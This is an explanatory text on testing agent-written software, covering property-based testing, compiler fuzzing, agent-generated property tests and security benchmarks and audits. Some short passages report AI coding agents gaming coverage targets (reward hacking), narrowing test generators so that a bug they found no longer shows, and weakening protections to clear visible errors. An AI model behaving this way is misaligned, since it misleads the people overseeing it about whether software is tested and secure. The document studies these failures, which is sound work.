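A developer can partly overcome this limitation by starting from the rules instead of the code. For each of the manager's rules, she can go through every address on the server and try to make a version that breaks the rule there. At the old address, she would look for an ownership check to delete and find none, which reveals the fault before she runs any tests. The same search would reveal the missing overlap check when a patient moves an appointment. But it only covers written rules, and the manager wrote none about how the application should store passwords.

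## What do randomly generated tests find that hand-picked ones miss?

The clinic's rescheduling fault and its simultaneous-booking fault are both missing checks, so a developer reading the code would find them only by thinking to look in the right place. Random testing requires less foresight because the developer states a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates random inputs to find one that breaks it.

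This method is called property-based testing. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced it in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. Python programmers use a similar library called Hypothesis.

### Properties, generators and shrinking

A property is a statement about a program that should be true for every valid input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write it as

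pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)) for every input x,

where f is the program, pre(x) means that x is valid, and P is the property. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so a generator produces random valid ones and the test checks P on each. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default.

For the clinic's refund rule, the input can be the number of minutes' notice before a 09:00 appointment. The property is that the patient gets a refund if and only if the notice is at least 1,440 minutes. The agent's day-before rule breaks this property for every notice from 541 to 1,439 minutes. If the generator draws 100 inputs from the whole preceding year, there is only a 16% chance that they include one of these, but 100 inputs from the last 48 hours are practically certain to.

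When a test fails, the tool simplifies the failing input, which is called shrinking. Suppose a test first fails with 1,112 minutes' notice. The tool tries smaller numbers, keeps any that still fail, and ends at 541, a cancellation at 23:59 the day before. With 540 minutes' notice, at midnight, the application gives the correct result. A developer who sees that the boundary is exactly midnight can guess that the code compares dates instead of counting hours.

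Randomly generated tests find a bug only if the generator produces an input that triggers it and the property being checked fails on that input. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program that drops certain repeated items. The program can still pass a test that only checks whether the output is in order. To catch the bug, a test has to check that the output contains the same items as the input, and the generator has to produce lists with repeats.

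### Random sequences and a simple model

Unlike a refund, which depends on a single cancellation, a double booking depends on earlier actions. A stateful test generates a random sequence of actions and compares the application with a model, a much simpler program that should make the same decisions. The clinic's model can be a list of appointments with one rule: accept a booking or a move unless the new time overlaps another appointment with the same clinician. It needs no passwords, web pages or payments. The tool starts with an empty calendar and sends each action to both programs. The test fails as soon as one program accepts an action that the other rejects.

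Suppose appointments last half an hour and a sequence of 40 random bookings, cancellations and moves ends in a disagreement. The tool deletes some of the actions, replays the rest from an empty calendar, and keeps any shorter sequence that still fails. It also tries simpler times. Eventually three steps remain:

1. Book 9:00.
2. Book 10:00.
3. Move the 10:00 appointment to 9:00.

The model rejects the move but the application accepts it, which is the rescheduling fault. The tool can't remove any of the steps, because without the first booking 9:00 would be free, and without the second there would be no other appointment to move there.

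The generator should choose from a small set of times so that appointments often clash. With two appointments in the calendar and 16 possible start times, randomly moving one has a 1 in 16 chance of landing it on the other, and 100 moves have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one clash. With the 4,000 start times in a working year, that chance is only 2.5%. An agent in Naziri and colleagues' study used the same approach to test the database PostgreSQL. It drew the values to sort by from a set of five plus a blank, so that rows often tied, and found a function that wrongly returned a blank for one of two tied rows.

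Another of their tests shows how useful a small model can be. The program cronie runs jobs at set times on Unix computers. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the timing rules in cronie's manual and compared the model's results with the times that cronie listed. One random schedule specified every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, but cronie also listed a run at midnight on Monday.

Common faults can hide rarer ones. Because the clinic's application refuses back-to-back appointments, many random sequences would fail for that reason and shrink to two steps, booking 9:00 and then 9:30. The developer would have to repair that fault, or make the generator avoid it, before the tool could search efficiently for others. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, had this problem with an NVIDIA compiler, which he couldn't repair because he didn't have the source code. He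 had an agent write the testing tool and change its generator after each discovery. In three days it found 40 programs that the compiler translated wrongly, although some of the errors probably had the same cause.

### Two requests at once

A stateful test that waits for each action to finish before sending the next will never expose the simultaneous-booking fault, so the tester has to send some requests at the same time. If two patients request the same free slot, exactly one should get it. More generally, the results should match what the model would give if it handled the same requests one at a time, in some order.

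Requests sent at the same time may still collide only rarely. If they collide once in 1,000 trials on average, the chance of seeing no collision in n trials is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. At ten trials a second, that takes about five minutes. Reaching the same 5% for a collision that happens once in a million trials would take about three and a half days, and the tester doesn't know the rate beforehand.

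Controlled scheduling avoids relying on luck. The test software pauses each request before every step that reads or writes shared data, and then decides which request continues. Two bookings, A and B, each have two steps, a lookup and a save, so there are six possible orders:

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| A looks up, A saves, B looks up, B saves | one booking |
| B looks up, B saves, A looks up, A saves | one booking |
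| A looks up, B looks up, A saves, B saves | double booking |
| A looks up, B looks up, B saves, A saves | double booking |
| B looks up, A looks up, A saves, B saves | double booking |
| B looks up, A looks up, B saves, A saves | double booking |

Four of the six orders expose the fault, so trying all six finds it every time. Two requests with ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders, so a tester can try a random sample or limit the number of interruptions. If one request may interrupt the other only once and must then run to the end, only 20 orders remain. Tests with this limit still find the clinic's fault, which appears when A looks up, B looks up and saves, and A saves. The test should use the same kind of database as the finished application, because the database might refuse the second save.

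Fault injection means making part of a system fail on purpose at a chosen moment. For example, the clinic's payment service might take a patient's money, but its reply never reaches the server. If the server assumes that the payment failed and tries again, the patient pays twice. To catch this, the tester can check that every payment has either one appointment or a refund. If a booking involves 12 steps that use the database or an outside service, the tester can interrupt it after each step and repeat the check. Hand-picked tests rarely cover such cases, because outside services seldom fail at the right moment while someone is testing.

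### A C compiler written by sixteen agents

The C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote is a good test of these methods because it passed many hand-picked tests before anyone tried random ones. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) that 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in two weeks, without internet access, for just under $20,000. He put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because agents given a faulty test would solve the wrong problem.

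At first, the agents worked through existing collections of compiler tests, each taking a different failure. This stopped working when they tried to compile Linux, because all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the script switched some of the new compiler's files to GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files.

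The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most collections and could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor. According to the project's documentation, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, PostgreSQL passed all 237 of its regression tests when built with the compiler. The documentation's only human-written paragraph advises against using the compiler and includes the warning "None of it has been validated for correctness."

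Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to provoke crashes or wrong behaviour. The fuzzers Csmith and YARPGen test compilers by generating random C programs. Testers use them to find miscompilations, in which the compiler reports no error but produces machine code that does the wrong thing. YARPGen computes in advance what each program should print. Csmith doesn't, so testers compile each of its programs in two ways and compare the results. Both tools have to avoid operations that the C standard leaves undefined, because the standard allows any result from them.

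In an early trial, the new compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026), whose research group created both fuzzers, then ran YARPGen repeatedly and shrank each program that failed. One shrunken program, about ten lines long, divided 3,357,492,005 by 3 and should have printed the whole-number part, 1,119,164,001.

Regehr gave each shrunken program to another agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and asked it to repair the compiler and add a test. The agent could compare the results with those of GCC and LLVM, another established compiler, but had no other guidance. The agent went badly wrong once, when careless shrinking had produced a program with undefined behaviour, and Regehr discarded that repair. After 11 successful repairs, he ran about 200,000 YARPGen programs overnight and found no miscompilations. He then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs and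 again found none.

Ten of the 11 bugs involved confusion over the size or sign of whole numbers. Regehr describes most of them as mistakes someone might make after not reading the C standard closely. Programs written by people probably mix number types in awkward ways much less often than random ones do, which would explain how the compiler could build so much real software correctly despite these bugs.

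Regehr's *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), published about three weeks later, mentions 34 miscompilation bugs instead of 11. He doesn't explain the difference in either essay. He or others may have found more with different settings or tools. The same tests are unlikely to have found another 23 in the repaired compiler, since 400,000 programs had just revealed none. The figure of 11 has better support because Regehr lists every repair.

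Eleven repairs were enough for the compiler to handle two large sets of random programs, which suggests that Lattner (2026) was too pessimistic about how it would perform on valid C programs. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner, who had built Clang, the part of LLVM that reads C, concluded from the compiler's source code that the agents had aimed at passing tests and that the compiler would not work well beyond them. Regehr had also thought the design might be too specialised to repair.

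### What can 200,000 tests without a failure prove?

Suppose a compiler miscompiles a proportion p of the programs a fuzzer generates. The chance that n independent programs all compile correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This equals 5% when pn is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on p is about 1.5 in 100,000. The same arithmetic gives the 2,995 trials needed for a 95% chance of catching a collision that happens once in 1,000.

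Regehr had used only YARPGen to find the bugs, so Csmith served as a hidden test set. The compiler's failure rate on Csmith programs fell from about 14% to at most 0.0015%, which is strong evidence that the agent had fixed general faults in the compiler and not just its failures on the particular programs Regehr supplied.

A low limit can still allow many failures when people use the software heavily. If the clinic's application passed 10,000 random sequences of actions, the limit would be 3 in 10,000. A clinic whose patients produced 50,000 similar sequences a year could have up to 15 failures a year. A tester would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure to lower the limit to one failure in a billion hours, the target that Butler and Finelli discuss.

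The rule also applies only to the kind of input the generator produces and to errors the test can detect. Csmith and YARPGen generate only valid programs, so they can't reveal that a compiler fails to reject invalid ones. SpecBench's hidden tests exposed this weakness in Anthropic's compiler, so on this point Lattner was right to doubt how well it would work beyond its tests.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that the compiler also contains code for an optimisation meant to make compiled programs run faster, but it had no effect in a few simple tests. A fuzzer that checks only whether compiled programs give the right answers can't detect this. Regehr suggests counting the instructions a compiled program executes and comparing the count with GCC's.

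A fuzzer may also stop finding bugs because its generator rarely reaches the code that contains them. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2023) describes ways to generate programs that trigger a compiler's loop optimisations much more often. *GapForge* (2026) presents a tool that generates programs aimed at parts of a compiler that earlier tests didn't reach. The tool found eight crashes and four miscompilations in GCC and LLVM, even though both had already been fuzzed for years.

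Randomly generated tests are particularly weak at finding timing faults. After his fuzzers slowed down, Lebar had agents read LLVM's code. They found a case where the compiler split an atomic write, which should take effect all at once, into two ordinary writes. This usually does no harm, but it can corrupt data if another part of the program reads between the two writes. Lebar thinks fuzzing would have had great difficulty finding this bug. According to its documentation, Anthropic's compiler accepts C's marker for atomic variables but ignores it. Csmith and YARPGen generate programs that do only one thing at a time, so they can't reveal the errors this causes.

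Regehr argues that the compiler would not have had its miscompilation bugs if the agents had used the two fuzzers while building it. This is plausible, and a fuzzer is harder to game than a fixed test suite because an agent can't store the answers for programs that haven't been generated yet. But the agents could still produce a compiler that handles only the kinds of programs the fuzzers generate. A better plan would be to give the agents one fuzzer and keep the other for evaluating the finished compiler.

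### Can agents write the properties themselves?

Property-based testing has always been less popular than ordinary testing, partly because people find it hard to think of good properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent do this for 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests and ran them. When a test failed, it decided whether the code or the test was wrong, then reported the bug or revised the test.

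The agent produced 984 reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of them by hand and judged 56% to be valid bugs, with a 95% interval from 42% to 70%. They considered 32% both valid and worth reporting to the package's developers. A model then scored all the reports, and of the 21 that received the maximum score, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

One of the bugs was in NumPy, a widely used package for numerical work. A function that should never return negative random numbers sometimes did, because of rounding errors. In a package for cloud computing, a function that should split a collection into chunks returned the first chunk repeatedly. The agent tested it by checking that joining the chunks gave back the original collection.

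The tests cost $5.56 per report, and Maaz and colleagues estimate that this comes to $9.93 per valid bug. Their estimate is probably too low for the full set of reports, because they drew their sample of 50 from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest.

Naziri and colleagues tested the same method with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that included databases and compilers, and submitted 180 bug reports. Developers had confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet decided on the other 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 had already been reported by other people. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, freezes or similar errors. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss.

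The share of valid findings depends heavily on how much checking came first:

| What people judged | Number judged | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of finished tests, before review (Naziri and colleagues) | 30 | 30% |
| Reports the agent had already checked (Maaz and colleagues) | 50 | 56% |
| Reports with full marks from a model (Maaz and colleagues) | 21 | 86% |
| Reports that researchers had reproduced, where developers reached a decision (Naziri and colleagues) | 112 | 97% |

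The two studies used different models and programs, so checking doesn't explain all of the increase. The 97% would also fall if developers rejected many of the 68 undecided reports. Even so, an agent's property tests will probably produce many false alarms without further review.

Newer work has made the search cheaper. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a testing library in which agents write and improve the generators. Keles found 349 bugs in 14 systems. In one trial, agents tested five programs for about eight hours and found 80 bugs for $330 in model fees, or about $4 per bug. Three of the programs were new versions of established tools, so the agents could compare them with the originals, but the clinic's application has no original to compare against.

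PBT-Bench measures how many bugs agents miss, which studies of real software can't do because nobody knows how many bugs the software contains. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing ones that the libraries' existing tests didn't detect. Detecting about a quarter of them required tests that made several calls or compared several runs. When told to write property-based tests, agents found between 42% and 83% of the bugs, depending on the model.

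Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% of the bugs with those instructions. When asked only to find a failing test, it stopped after exposing one bug, although the libraries it tested contained three or four on average. Nearly all of the improvement came from telling it to use Hypothesis and test the whole documented specification. Different models also missed different bugs. Together, eight models using two sets of instructions found all but two of the 365 bugs.

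### Weak properties and narrow generators

An agent can take a property from the wrong source. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 78% of the tests checked a property stated in documentation. The clinic's application has only the manager's four rules and whatever the agent wrote, so a property can repeat the misreading of the refund rule, as the agent's own tests did.

Documentation can also leave out what a developer intended. The agent in Maaz and colleagues' study reported that a date package sometimes placed Easter on a day other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was intentional because the package supports different calendar systems, though they agreed it was confusing. Only the manager can settle such cases for the clinic.

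Some properties are true but too weak. "No clinician has two appointments at once" holds for an application that refuses every booking, so the tests also need a property specifying which bookings it must accept. The PostgreSQL test had a similar gap. It discarded every query the database rejected, so it couldn't have detected a valid query that PostgreSQL wrongly rejected.

A generator can produce too narrow a range of inputs, which is hard to notice when the tests pass. In Keles's five-program trial, the tests found 80 bugs but ran only 22% to 36% of each program's code. Giving an agent a target for its generator, such as running more code or producing more varied inputs, can lead to reward hacking. Keles found that agents could score higher on such targets without making the tests better at finding bugs, and describes this as an unsolved problem.

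An agent can also narrow a generator after finding a bug. In one of Naziri and colleagues' sessions, the agent reported a failure in a function that rearranges data, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure, so running that test alone would not have revealed the bug. The clinic's agent might do the same with refunds. If it assumed that the patient should get the money back, it could dismiss a failure at 18:00 on Monday as a false alarm and remove evening cancellations from the generator. Naziri and colleagues recommend that agents record every input they exclude, which would let the manager see that evening cancellations were missing and ask why.

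## How is security tested when the request never mentions it?

An ordinary test of the clinic's application might log in as a patient, ask for her record and check that the right one comes back. This test passes at every address on the server, including the older one with no ownership check, because the patient is allowed to see her own record. The fault appears only when she asks for somebody else's. Security specialists call this broken access control, meaning a missing or incomplete check on who may see or change something.

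Security depends on forbidden actions failing, and there are far more of those than permitted ones. If the clinic has 1,000 patients and each may open only their own record, there are 1,000 permitted combinations of patient and record and 999,000 forbidden ones. An attacker can also type a database command into a name field, or forge the token the server uses to identify users. Nobody can list every action that should fail, so testers can't check security by working through a specification, as they can with the features an application should have.

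A tester can check for broken access control without trying all 999,000 forbidden combinations, because they usually run the same few lines of code. For each address, the tester can make one request as the wrong patient and another without logging in, which comes to 80 requests for 40 addresses. The tester has to take the list of addresses from the server's code, because the interface no longer uses the old address.

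### What counts as proof of a vulnerability?

A security oracle checks whether a program has a particular kind of vulnerability. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that returns 0 if the program shows a vulnerability of that kind and 1 if it doesn't. Testers often build one from an exploit, a scripted attack with an observable effect. For example, to test whether a server lets strangers read private files, the script can put a random string in a private file and then try to make the server return it.

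A server that returns the string is certainly vulnerable, but one that doesn't might still be vulnerable to another attack. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a well-made exploit is a complete oracle because it accepts every secure program, but it is unsound because it also accepts some insecure ones. The share of programs that survive a set of exploits is therefore an upper limit on the share that are secure. A program that does nothing also survives every exploit, so the better benchmarks also require programs to pass functional tests.

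Exploits are one of five common ways to look for vulnerabilities:

| Method | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis: search the source code for known insecure patterns | Secret keys written in the code, unsafe functions | Missing checks, and anything that depends on how the application runs |
| Dependency check: compare the outside packages an application uses with public lists of faulty ones | Known vulnerabilities in those packages | Faults in the application's own code |
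| Dynamic scan: send probing requests to the running application | Missing protective settings, some ways to slip in commands | Addresses that no page links to, and broken rules about who may see what |
| Executed exploit: carry out a particular attack | Proof that the attack works | Every attack that nobody scripted |
| Manual testing: devise attacks from what the application is for | Broken access control, altered prices, forged logins | Whatever the tester doesn't think of |

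The first three methods would probably miss the fault at the clinic's old address. Its code looks like an ordinary database lookup and doesn't depend on a faulty package. A dynamic scanner that follows links would never reach the address, and a scanner that did reach it would receive a normal-looking record with no sign that it belonged to another patient. An exploit or a manual test would expose the fault, but only if someone aimed it at that address.

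In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) used four of the five methods on small web applications written by Claude Code and recorded which method found each fault. Removing duplicates and ten false alarms left 75 confirmed findings. Of these, 28 came only from static analysis, 24 only from dynamic scanning, 11 only from manual testing, and just 12 from more than one method. The dependency check found nothing.

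The worst fault was in a task management application, which signed its login tokens with a secret key written in the source code. Anyone with the key could forge a token for any user and take over the account. Manual testing confirmed that the attack worked, which no scanner had shown. The most serious automated alert, a warning that users could run their own database commands, was false. Anyone who relied on the scanners would have spent time on the false alarm and missed the account takeover.

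Static analysis is easy enough to run on all the code, but a clean result is weak evidence that the code is secure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an evaluation of code from GitHub Copilot, an early AI assistant, in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

### Attacking whole servers automatically

Early studies focused on short programs, and in one study about 40% of the programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests complete servers. It has 28 scenarios, each describing a server's addresses and what each address should do. Models had to build every scenario with 14 web toolkits, which makes 392 tasks. The finished servers are tested with exploits. Some use only the server's addresses, as an outside attacker would, while others also use access to the server's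 internals, for example to check whether the database stores passwords as plain text.

OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, built correct servers in 62% of tasks, and exploits succeeded against around half of the correct programs each model wrote. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 56% for producing servers that are both correct and secure.

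Each scenario took about three hours of expert work. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, had language models do most of it, in three steps:

1. GPT-5 invents a scenario, and four models write trial solutions.
2. GPT-5 writes functional tests. When a solution fails one, GPT-5 has to judge whether the solution or the test is wrong, and then repairs it. The scenario survives only if at least one solution ends up passing every test.
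3. GPT-5 looks for likely vulnerabilities and writes an exploit for each.

To check an exploit, GPT-5 makes a second version of one of the trial solutions, either repairing the vulnerability or introducing it. The model works from a description of the vulnerability and doesn't see the exploit's code. The system keeps the exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one. This is the same idea as mutation testing, with the vulnerable version as the mutant.

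A new scenario takes about two hours and costs $3.90 in model fees, plus 15 minutes for a person to check it. When von Arx and colleagues ran the last two steps on BaxBench's own scenarios, they got 71 exploits and found only one invalid. On the 40 new scenarios they built, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct servers in 83% of tasks, but servers that were both correct and secure in only 36%.

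### Do newer agents write safer code?

Newer models write working code much more often, but the security of their code has improved less. The most widely reported evidence is Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, a study of four models from 2026. Checkmarx, which sells security-testing software, commissioned and paid for the study. It says The Weather Report, the research organisation that carried out the study, kept control of the design and conclusions.

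The study reran two existing benchmarks, totaling 200 tasks, on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that the models' code worked 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx's summary instead gives this range as a share of the working code. If that is right, 20% to 34% of all answers met both conditions, which barely changes the conclusion.

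In several cases, a model identified the right defence in its planning notes but left it out of the code. Making the model list possible attacks before it wrote code raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43% and 49%.

These results benefit a company that sells security tools, but researchers with no such product have found much the same. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, one of the two benchmarks. Its 186 tasks ask for features in real open-source projects. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 57% of them and secure code for only 11.8%. Endor Labs, another security vendor, ranks newer agents on a 200-task version in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Its results suggest that a functional score is a poor guide to which agent is safer. Two agents tied for the best functional score, at 84.9%, but one produced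 secure code for 24.0% of tasks and the other for 11.2%.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and removed the code around each one. An agent had to rewrite a single function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, for 450 tasks in total. The instructions described what the code must do and never mentioned security.

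Hidden functional tests must pass on both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the original project, so they can't penalise an agent for including or avoiding the vulnerability. Hidden security tests must fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one. Wu and colleagues also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when the program runs, and confirmed that the security tests still failed.

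Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the model that now leads Vibe Code Bench, did best on security, but its code was both functional and secure on only 25.1% of tasks. On 252 of the 450 tasks, no agent produced secure code. Some of the researchers work for the team that makes Qwen, which was also tested and finished in the middle.

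One task was to rebuild a service that imports data from uploaded files in YAML, a text format. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines of code and 33 checks of its own, and its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the program read the files with a YAML library's default settings, which let an attacker upload a file that makes the program create unintended kinds of objects, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe setting and passed. Kimi K3's 33 checks couldn't have revealed the flaw, because they tested only whether the import worked.

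The agents did best at avoiding memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, producing code that was both functional and secure in 34.3% of those tasks. The figure was 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for tasks where the code could reveal too much information. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that careful programmers check the length of a list anyway, while nothing in the code indicates which data a stranger may see. This is bad news for the clinic, whose most sensitive rules concern access to records.

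### Does it help to ask for security?

To study the effect of leaving security out of the request, Andročec had Claude Code build each of six small web applications twice, in separate sessions, from prompts that were identical except for an added section of security requirements. The versions built without that section had 51 confirmed security findings, including all 13 that he rated high or critical, compared with 24 in the versions built with it. All six applications improved when the section was included. Because each version was built only once, some of the difference could be due to chance.

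Three months later, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) described a larger experiment. Two agents each built 100 applications twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without, for a total of 400. Adding the paragraph reduced automated findings from about 20 per application to between 13 and 14, with a similar effect for both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

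But the applications directly installed roughly twice as many outside packages, up from about three to more than six. High-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344, so the earlier result of no serious findings didn't hold up. The paragraph mentions passwords and session cookies, and agents often responded by adding login software to applications that had no users. Some also chose password and database packages that bring in many others. Twelve applications that used only simpler equivalents had no high-severity package warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the heavier packages averaged 5.1. Naming suitable packages in the prompt might therefore prevent most of these warnings, though nobody has tested this in a controlled experiment.

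The larger study had a third fewer findings, but nobody confirmed them by hand, and most of the improvement was in things like missing protective settings, which a scanner easily detects. The number of ways to break in may not have fallen by as much.

Even a short request for secure code can help. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities" and reran four agents. For three of them, the share of tasks that were both functional and secure rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, to at most 46.2%. For the fourth, it rose by about one point. In the Checkmarx-funded study, a general instruction to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 points on the tasks set in real projects. Even with these instructions, less than half of the code in each study was both functional and secure.

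Security instructions can also make code too strict. Farinha gave a model relevant requirements from a security manual before it attempted BaxBench's 28 scenarios. Among the servers that passed the functional tests, the share with no successful exploit rose from 17 of 26 to 18 of 21. That was a gain of only one server, because five fewer passed the functional tests. One failed because it required passwords of at least eight characters and the test used "pass1". The scenario didn't specify a password length, so the test is as much at fault as the server. The sample is small, and Farinha also wrote the manual.

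The clinic's manager had already asked for access control in her third rule, which lets patients see only their own records. The agent applied the rule to the current page but overlooked the old address, so repeating the rule might not have helped. The old address could also make later code less secure. Sun and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in two versions of a project that differed in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. Across 20 such pairs in real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. Warning the agents about existing code reduced the effect but didn't remove it. An agent that adds a page for test results to the clinic's application might copy the code for the old address, which lacks the access check.

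### Are these tests too harsh or too lenient?

Every SusVibes task comes from code where a human developer once introduced a vulnerability. Wu and colleagues also started from known vulnerabilities, and for most of their tasks they favoured ones that had needed large repairs. Many features give an agent no opportunity to make a serious security mistake, so a score of 25% on such tasks doesn't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is vulnerable.

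Results are much better on shorter tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) uses 119 tasks, each requiring a single function. When four freely downloadable models received no security advice, 29.2% of their working programs failed the security tests. With a system that looks up relevant weaknesses and tests for them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote code that was both functional and secure 92.1% of the time. These tasks also target known weaknesses, so targeting them can't be the only reason scores are low on larger projects.

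The benchmarks also can't show that agents write less secure code than people do, because none of them gives people the same tasks under the same conditions. Zhao and colleagues chose the SusVibes tasks because the original developers had made mistakes on them, so those developers would score zero. Andročec summarises three studies from 2023 that compared code written with and without AI assistants, with conflicting results. In one, people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it secure. Another found only a small effect, and the third found that Copilot was not consistently worse than human developers. All three predate agents that build whole applications.

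Farinha raises a different objection, that a model may score low either because it can't write a protection or because nobody asked for one. The difference matters to a company trying to improve the model, but much less to a manager who never mentions security, because she gets a vulnerable application either way.

All these objections suggest that the scores make agents look worse than they are. The limits of exploits have the opposite effect, because a program counts as secure if no exploit targets its flaw. Von Arx and colleagues ran their new exploits on programs that BaxBench had already judged. The new exploits flagged more than twice as many insecure programs as the ones written by BaxBench's experts.

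Among 2,227 correct programs, the new exploits also missed 164 that BaxBench had flagged, mostly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text. BaxBench's servers have an average of only two addresses each, yet each set of exploits still missed flaws that the other found. The clinic's application has many more addresses, and nobody has written any exploits for it.

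## How secure are agent-built applications already in use?

Security benchmarks mostly use tasks that invite a particular mistake, so they can't show how common vulnerabilities are in the applications people use. The best evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who audited 200 agent-written applications on the public internet. One, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information. It also had a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the server and take full control of it.

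### Finding applications that agents wrote

Agents leave traces in the code they write. Claude Code keeps its settings in a folder with a recognisable name, and Lovable, a website where people build applications by describing them, adds its name to the pages it generates. Deng and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for these traces and found 74,800 projects. They removed tutorials, very small or very large projects, and projects with almost no documentation, which left 38,078.

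Agents usually sign the changes they make. Deng and colleagues counted a project as vibe-coded only if an agent had signed its first change, at least 90% of all its changes, and at least 90% of its lines. In projects below that threshold, they still found substantial logic written by people. In all, 9,041 projects met the criteria. The signatures don't show whether anybody read the code, so some of these projects may belong to developers who reviewed every line.

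About 96% of the projects were web applications, and 984 of those were live. The audit covered a random sample of 200 of the live applications.

### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 vulnerabilities

Two AI agents, one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other GPT-5.3-Codex, each searched every application's code for vulnerabilities twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. The four audits per application produced 11,150 reports in total, many of them duplicates.

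After merging duplicates and checking that an agent had introduced each fault, Deng and colleagues had 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced whether an attacker's input could reach the faulty code and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers independently examined each remaining candidate and kept it only if both considered it exploitable, which left 1,186. About 44% of the 2,125 candidates failed one of these two checks, so an owner who asks an agent for a list of vulnerabilities is likely to get many false alarms.

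Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%, with a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those 182 was six vulnerabilities. The researchers rated severity on a standard scale that combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do. They rated 18.47% of the vulnerabilities critical and 47.30% high.

Broken access control was the most common problem, affecting 64% of the applications. Injection, where an application runs an attacker's text as code or a database command, affected 54%, and faults in login and identity checks affected 51.5%. Applications of up to 5,000 lines had 2.13 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 12.38 for those over 20,000 lines, but the smaller ones had more per thousand lines.

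### Eight ways the faults arose

For each vulnerability, two researchers read the code, its history and any comments, and worked out how the fault had got there. They ended up with eight explanations:

| How the fault arose | Vulnerabilities | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| The code lacks a protection that nobody explicitly requested | 658 | 58% |
| The agent chose an insecure design that was good enough for a demo | 174 | 79% |
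| A security measure reached only part of the code | 110 | 66% |
| The agent weakened a protection to fix a visible error | 100 | 77% |
| The agent left a necessary step to the user | 72 | 67% |
| Temporary code stayed in the finished application | 50 | 90% |
| The agent relied on something that doesn't exist | 13 | 62% |
| The instructions themselves called for something insecure | 9 | 100% |

The permission check that protected new addresses but left eleven older ones open belongs in the third row, as does the clinic's ownership fault. Agents also make the reverse mistake, adding a new page without a protection that the rest of the application has.

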